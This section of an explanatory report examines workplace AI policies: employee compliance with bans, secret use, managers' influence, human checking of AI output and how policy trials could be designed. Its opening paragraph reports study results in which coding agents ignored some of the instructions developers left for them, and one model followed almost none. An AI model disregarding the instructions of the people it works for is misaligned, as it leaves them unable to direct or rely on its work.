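Researchers have tested how the wording of instructions affects compliance more precisely on software than on staff. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compared ways of phrasing the instructions in *AGENTS.md*, a file that developers leave in a project for coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78% of the time and conditional ones 64% of the time, and adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, followed fewer than 1.5%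 of instructions however they were phrased. An insurer should therefore write its email agent's instructions as plain commands, but expect it to ignore some of them.

### Bans

A ban is the easiest rule to understand, and the freelancers disagreed least about what a policy allowed when it prohibited AI outright. But people can understand a ban and still break it, and some of the best evidence on that comes from a small group with unusually strong reasons to disobey.

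*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (Cha, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked at companies that didn't allow generative AI, and five of those eight said they used it secretly. Three people described using a personal laptop to keep the AI off the company's machines. Even if the eight had been a random sample, the true share could lie anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths, and they were far from random. One interviewee said that finding a missing bracket could take a whole day with a screen reader but took ChatGPT moments, whereas a sighted programmer can find one by glancing at the screen. Colleagues who lose less from a ban may be more willing to obey it. However, some of the three who didn't admit to secret use may also have used AI.

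The interviews also show how partial restrictions can encourage people to hide how they use AI. One person, whose company allowed only certain models, benefited greatly from them but described the work to the company in deliberately general terms for fear of new restrictions. The employer therefore knew little about a use that would have been a strong argument for keeping the tools. Employers should ask about disability before imposing a ban, because an exception for someone who needs the tool may be both fairer and easier to supervise than secret use.

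Freelancers also tended not to disclose AI use when clients banned it. These clients expected freelancers to tell them if they used AI anyway, but many freelancers thought that disclosure would only confirm their misconduct. The more a policy encouraged AI use, the more willing freelancers were to disclose it, but clients with permissive policies often thought disclosure unnecessary.

A ban may well reduce AI use, but none of these studies measured by how much. Suppose 60 of an employer's 100 staff use AI, 40 through the business account and 20 through personal ones. If a ban persuades 30 of them to stop and the other 30 all use personal accounts, total use halves, but the number of people using AI outside any contract rises from 20 to 30. Whether that is an improvement depends on what those 30 people paste into the tools. An employer can make a ban more likely to work by also blocking AI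 websites. The one Australian network operator that reported no shadow AI had done this.

### Prescribing a way of working

Some employers not only permit AI use but also tell people how to work with it. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft tested one such procedure on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who worked in pairs with access to Microsoft's Copilot. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business.

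Half of the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to talk through their plan on a video call and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript. Their documents scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for the first group. They were also less likely to finish. Of the 97 pairs in each group, 71 produced a document, compared with 93 in the first group.

The paper lists several reasons to be careful with this result. All the pairs with a free choice worked in the morning and all those with a procedure worked in the afternoon, so tiredness or a technical problem in one session could account for some of the gap. The researchers argue that tiredness alone is unlikely to explain it, because the gap was about three times the size of the largest time-of-day effects in earlier research. An AI model graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher scores.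 Pairs who worked freely wrote 740 words on average, against 454 for the others, and allowing for length cut the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Adjusting for the missing documents left a gap of 3.3 to 7.0 points.

Many people also couldn't follow the procedure. Of the 165 who reported what happened, 77 never managed to meet their partner on a call and only 37 worked with Copilot together as intended. The pairs who did so still scored lower than those who worked freely, although that comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

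The Gap experiment is a warning about rules that fix each step of a task before anyone knows the best method. Copilot had to write from a conversation, without the documents and local knowledge that the employees had. Both groups could use the same tool on the same data, so the experiment didn't test an AI policy in the usual sense. It is no reason to drop a rule that every summary must be compared with the original, since that rule leaves people free to work in their own way.

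In the afternoon, the same employees also took a short course that encouraged them to treat AI as a thinking partner, while the morning group had ordinary training on Copilot's features. The average quality of their next document was similar in both groups (18.1 and 17.3 out of 20), and the difference could easily be chance. More of the afternoon group got full marks, but the researchers chose that measure after seeing that 68% of all documents had received them, and more than half of the afternoon group handed in nothing. The course may have helped, but this experiment doesn't show that it did.

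### Managers between the rule and the work

Most employees learn from their manager how seriously to take a policy. One of the blind and low-vision interviewees, who sometimes supervises other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use a few times and expected to keep doing so as long as people used it responsibly. In practice, staff at that company worked under this person's judgement.

Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, looked for the same thing in Gallup's panel of American employees, using data on more than 30,000 people from 2023 to early 2026. Those who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after controlling for personal characteristics and other features of the workplace. They were also more likely to say they trusted their leaders and received feedback that helped them develop.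 Makridis, who works with Gallup, concludes that employees infer the strategy more from how managers behave than from formal policy.

This reading is plausible, but it is based on a correlation between survey answers. Nobody observed what the managers said or compared it with a written document, and people who use AI a lot may pay more attention to announcements about it. Some findings are more convincing because they come from following the same people over time. Frequent users were more engaged at work if the strategy was clear, but this link shrank by about 70% when Makridis compared each person with themselves over time instead of with other people. Most of the original link therefore reflected lasting differences between people, or changes that affected everyone.

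The panel also provides rare evidence about harm to staff. Frequent AI users reported more burnout than others if they saw no clear strategy. Among people who had changed employer, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations, and a clear strategy offset most of it. Perhaps people who know what their employer expects worry less about breaking a rule or falling behind.

Managers' own attitudes can change quickly. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another summarised evidence that it raises productivity, and a neutral one described AI companies. Managers who saw the video about jobs were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less inclined to adopt AI in their teams or recommend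 it. About two in three of them scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI.

The experiment has the strongest design in this area because the researchers published their plan in advance and assigned the videos at random. But it measured managers' stated intentions immediately after watching, not what they did the following month. If even part of the effect lasts, a team's access to an approved tool may depend on what its manager read that week. An insurer that lets the leaders of 20 teams decide who may use the assistant should expect several different policies. It is better for the working group to decide on access once, so that team leaders can then help people with the tasks.

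### Do people catch errors when told to check?

Almost every AI policy relies on a person checking the output. How well that works depends on how many errors people find, and experiments suggest that telling them to look for errors is not enough.

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any AI error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because finding an error meant extra work. Paying people for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked automation.

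Many offices have the same disincentive. If a claims handler who finds a mistake in a summary has to rewrite the whole summary, approving it is the quickest way to clear the queue. An insurer could let handlers reject a bad summary with one click and work from the customer's policy instead. It could also assign spot checks to the employee least impressed by the summaries.

A second experiment with bonuses had a similar result. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether answers were correct, some with AI assistance. A bonus for accuracy didn't raise their overall accuracy, with or without the AI. People who miss errors even when paid to catch them probably aren't being lazy, so stricter wording in a policy is unlikely to help much.

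Checking an agent is harder because there is a whole series of actions to review. Agents often provide a record of their steps, but user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading such records missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. This is a problem for employers because a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask anyone else.

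The people in these experiments were mostly doing unfamiliar tasks for researchers. An experienced handler with the customer's policy open on the same screen may do much better. The insurer could measure this by planting 20 false statements among a month's summaries, counting how many the handlers catch, and removing the rest before any letter goes out. If they caught 14, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 70%, though with so few planted errors the true figure could be from about 46% to 88%. Repeating the test every few months would narrow that range and show whether attention fades. The insurer should tell staff that it runs such tests, and it shouldn't use the results to discipline anyone, because that would give handlers a new reason to resent checking.

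### The trials nobody has run

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned employees different versions of an AI policy and measured what they did. Nahar and colleagues randomised wording, but their participants were students designing explanations. The trial at a large European bank randomises training and emails, and the Gap researchers varied a working method. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which Microsoft and 66 large firms gave randomly chosen workers access to Copilot, so employers are evidently willing to take part in experiments on this scale. The same firms could have given half their teams a one-page policy and the other half a longer one.

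One practical obstacle is that serious harm is rare. Let p₁ be the share of staff who put restricted data into a public chatbot in a year under the old policy, and p₂ the share under the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If the new wording halves the share from 2% to 1%, that is about 2,300 in each group. The trial would need more if it assigned whole teams, as it probably should, since colleagues who sit together will compare their rules. The insurer, with 300 staff, could detect only a dramatic change, such as a fall from 20% to 8%. Small employers would have to pool their results.

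The harm is also difficult to measure. Incident reports are a poor measure, because a policy that promises not to punish honest mistakes should encourage staff to report more of them. The insurer's reports might double in the first year while actual leaks fell, making the policy look like a failure. Sampling outgoing traffic, as Eindhoven's council did, doesn't depend on what staff report. An employer that did this for a month before introducing its policy, and again afterwards, would know whether less personal data was leaving through its own network, but would miss whatever staff typed into their phones.
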